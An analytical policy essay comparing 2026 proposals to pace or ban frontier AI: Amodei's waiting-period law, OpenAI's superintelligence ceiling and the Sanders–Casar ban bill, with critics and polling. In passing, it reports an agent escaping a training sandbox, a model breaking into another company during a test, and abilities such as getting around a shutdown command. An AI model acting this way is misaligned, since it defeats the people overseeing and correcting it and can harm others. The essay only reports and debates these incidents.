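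His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees, as some large banks do with bank supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

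### What would a pacing law require?

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible American law. It would apply only to frontier companies and has five parts, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, not only when they release it, and report serious incidents.
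2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators can block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later frontier models. An agency can extend the wait, and safety research is exempt.
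5. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules.

The waiting period is the most specific of these proposals. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if each one had to finish its wait before work on the next began.

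| Time to build and test a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A wait matters little while a new model takes half a year to build. It would matter far more if AI cut that to ten days, when people would also have the least time to check anything. The table exaggerates the effect, because a company could use the wait to start on the next model with its own staff and an older model. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a much more capable model.

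Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed rules would still let companies move too fast. Nothing in them, he said, would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The last row of the table supports his view. A company that needed ten days to build a model could produce five generations a year even with a 60-day wait, compared with two for a company that needs six months and never waits. The fifth part of Amodei's law might stop such a company, but only if the agency set its thresholds low enough.

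On the same day, OpenAI published Altman and Brockman's proposal for a rising ceiling on superintelligence. They want companies to adopt the ceiling as a shared standard and to pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

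### How have voluntary limits fared?

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models improve. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes sense if a pause would only put a less careful company in front. But it removes the promise in a close race, when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest. By Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise will rarely apply.

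OpenAI paused work on its models several times in 2026. Axios reported that Altman told an interviewer the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. In August OpenAI said it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. By late November a newer model, GPT-6.2, was available.

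These pauses show that a company can stop in the middle of a race, at least for weeks. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when it had fixed enough to resume. It also paused after something had gone wrong or its own staff had objected, so the pauses are weak evidence that it would stop before an incident.

Anthropic's latest delay is different in that respect. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. In the meantime it has moved staff to security and monitoring, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also paused the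 general release of new frontier models and started a trial of the waiting period, set at 14 days instead of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. Diario TI notes that he describes all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Anthropic had gone public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a six-month delay, or to one that let a rival pull ahead. Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, so at least one competitor has not slowed its releases.

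Anthropic and OpenAI have also only partly kept their promise to admit outside evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) praises both companies for making the promise but says that neither has given evaluators an employee's full access, because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that required risk reports will reveal much if a company wants to hide something. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping a separate policy of its own. Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and the events of 2026 support him.

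### The bills to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

According to the early summary by Sanders and Casar, the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous AI abilities, such as getting around a shutdown command. The sponsors compare the act's prison sentences, of up to 20 years, to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes as being broken up. The sponsors also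 want the United States to seek a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls.

Several people who work at AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Fortune reported both statements in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) and considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

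The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December and again demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

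*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers in Britain are also seeking a ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has put forward a bill, and the campaign group ControlAI has drafted its own legislation. Bills from MPs outside the government seldom become law unless ministers support them. A British ban would bind Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but could not by itself stop Google from doing the same work in California.

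The table compares the American bill with the two company proposals.

| | Amodei's law | OpenAI's shared standards | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers could not do | Pass a threshold without matching safeguards, or put a much more capable model straight to work on its successors | Pass a threshold without demonstrating safeguards | Build superintelligence, or develop other advanced AI before the rules are ready |
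| Who would decide | A qualified agency | Companies at first, with a larger role for society later | Congress and a new department |
| Numbers given | 60 to 90 days' wait | None | A compute threshold for the pause |
| What would happen to violators | Regulators could block the model | Not stated | Prison, or the company's breakup |
| When the limit would rise | When safeguards improve | When safeguards and people improve | Only if Congress changed the law |

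### Does slowing down remove the danger?

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues that slowing down does not remove the risk of extinction. If a superintelligence would escape human control however gradually people approached it, pacing would only delay the loss of control. Sanders similarly compares AI development to a car heading for a cliff, whose driver should brake rather than ease off the gas.

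The strength of this argument against pacing depends on how quickly safety research can reduce the risk. Suppose that launching a superintelligence now had a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe. If research cut the risk by a tenth each year, two extra years would lower it only to about 16 percent, and reaching 1 percent would take about 28 years. If research halved the risk each year, two years would lower it to 5 percent, and a little over four would lower it to 1 percent. Amodei's claim that a year or two could greatly reduce the danger is therefore true only if safety research works very quickly, and nobody has measured how quickly it works.

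Supporters of pacing can answer that their limits depend on results rather than time, so a company that couldn't demonstrate adequate safeguards would have to stay below the threshold for 28 years if necessary. If regulators applied this rule strictly, it would amount to a conditional prohibition, since nobody could build a superintelligence until someone had shown that people would stay in control of it. A ban wouldn't necessarily be permanent either, because a later Congress could repeal it. The main difference is whom developers would have to convince: a majority in Congress and usually the president under the bill, only the agency under Amodei's law, and perhaps only one another under OpenAI's proposal.

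Much then depends on the test for passing a threshold. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think that approving models one by one is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams quotes them as expecting companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The objection is serious, because an agency would be making these judgments under pressure from some of the world's richest companies, and a single mistaken approval could be catastrophic.

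A ban would require less of regulators, who would have to recognize a superintelligence but not certify that one was safe. Under the bill, however, the new department would still have to approve advanced systems that fall short of superintelligence, using much the same tests. If those tests missed a dangerous ability, the department might also fail to notice that a system had become superintelligent.

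Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he says, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. The worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out, and thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, he must think the benefits and the prospects for safety justify continuing even without a race. He would then have to explain why he expects to succeed at safety and how Anthropic would discover its mistake in time to stop if it were wrong.

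Pacing could let Chinese companies catch up. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day waits in a year could shorten that lead by up to six months if Chinese companies didn't wait too. He would try to lengthen the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centers. Those measures might allow a few years of waiting, but a threshold that no company could safely pass for decades would need China's agreement, as a ban would.

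### Whom do the companies' proposals serve?

OpenAI's proposal, like Pachocki's, sets no first limit and doesn't specify who would check it. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal also specifies no consequences for a company that breaks the rules. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Amodei gives no values for his capability thresholds either.

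Omitting a number doesn't prove bad faith, because nobody knows which score on which test marks the beginning of serious danger, and legislators often leave such details to an agency, as they do with drugs. Even so, companies can't violate a limit until someone sets one. Downes's criticism is fairer to OpenAI than it would be to Amodei, who asks for binding law and wants regulators to have the power to stop a training run.

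Other critics think the proposals would benefit the companies too much. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, says that established companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei, who says a lot about aligning AI, doesn't address how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside evaluators would come from a movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

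These charges are plausible but incomplete. A law that covered only frontier companies would not apply to small firms until they built a frontier model, though it would make building one more expensive. A waiting period would also do the most harm to whichever company had automated the most research, which may be Anthropic. The worry about evaluators is a good reason to have the government license and pay them, and to publish their findings, but it is not a reason to go without evaluation.

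Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essay. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, agrees with many of the essay's proposals. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have supported was a draft the industry wrote in October. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now recommends nearly the opposite. Bullock predicts the company will keep opposing strong legislation, and suggests that someone write the law Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

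Amodei says that passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. Anthropic's lobbying in the new Congress will be much better evidence of his intentions than the essay is. But even if he is insincere, the law he describes could still be a good one.

### Is a ban premature?

Townhall's *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, considers a ban premature. It argues that most incidents blamed on rogue AI result from human choices, that nobody can predict what AI will become, and that Sanders would accept a real recession to prevent a hypothetical disaster.

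The point about human choices is partly right, since OpenAI ran its July tests without using monitoring it already had. But people will keep making careless choices, so it matters how much damage a more capable system could do when they do. Nobody can predict the future of AI, as Townhall says, but that also makes it hard to be confident that waiting is safe. The recession argument is about another of Sanders's proposals, a moratorium on new data centers. It could still apply to the pause in his bill, because the value of AI companies depends on the expectation that their models will keep improving.

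Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid. The sponsors could fix this by narrowing the bill's list of warning signs while keeping the ban. Banning something that doesn't exist yet takes little away from anyone today. The ban also needs to pass early, because a law against building superintelligence is useless once somebody has built one.

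The temporary pause is much more vulnerable to the charge. It would immediately stop advanced development, including work that might be harmless, and would last until a department that doesn't yet exist had written its rules. Federal agencies often take years to write complicated rules. A president who opposed the law could also prolong the pause by delaying the department, or end it quickly by appointing a secretary who wrote weak rules. A fixed deadline for the rules, with a default if the department missed it, would reduce both dangers.

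### The case against imposed limits

Donald Trump's main argument for lighter rules is that China could catch up. He has also played down wider worries about AI and warned that strict regulation might slow American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His administration's alternative is a voluntary White House accord, which the heads of six technology companies signed in September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Amodei welcomed the accord but said that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public.

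The fear of losing to China is the best argument against strict American rules without a treaty. It is a weaker argument against rules that come with tighter export controls, as Amodei proposes. It also assumes that faster progress makes the United States safer, but being ahead would not help the Americans if they lost control of their own system. In practice, the administration has not ruled out compulsion, since the Commerce Department took Fable away from its users in June.

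Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues for leaving the decision to each company. In September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and he cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. A company usually knows its own systems better than a regulator does, and Meta's delay shows that companies sometimes act on that knowledge. But a company that holds back alone loses time, while most of the people it protects are not its customers or shareholders. Leaving the decision to each company would also make the public dependent on the least careful frontier company. Muse had broken into another company in a test that, according to Meta, a contractor had set up incorrectly.

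Trump could veto any bill that reaches him, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal ban is therefore very unlikely before his term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his mind or many Republicans break with him. Steve Bannon did join Sanders at a September conference on AI legislation. A pacing law is more likely to pass because some of the companies say they want one, but Trump would have to accept it too.

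### What do polls show?

Polls have found majorities for both strict rules and a ban, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI. Time reported that 87 percent would require developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them, and 60 percent would outlaw the development of AI smarter than people. At least 27 percent therefore supported the safety requirement but not a ban.

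In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, 64 percent wanted superhuman AI held back. That figure combines people who would wait until such AI is proven safe and controllable with people who would never develop it. Only the second group clearly wants a permanent ban. The first might be content with pacing if the tests were strict enough.

Mentioning a drawback does not always reduce support. Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults in the spring of 2025 whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, and 80 percent said it should. Mentioning disagreement among experts may matter more. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 Americans in 2023 on the proposed six-month pause, told them that some experts opposed it, and found 51 percent in favor and 25 percent against.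 Polls that mentioned only the letter's supporters had found about 60 percent in favor.

All these surveys predate the break-in at Hugging Face, so opinion may have shifted since. Majorities supported both a ban and a law like Amodei's, but none of the surveys asked people to choose between them. Sanders and Amodei can therefore both claim public support for limits, but neither can show that the public prefers his proposal.
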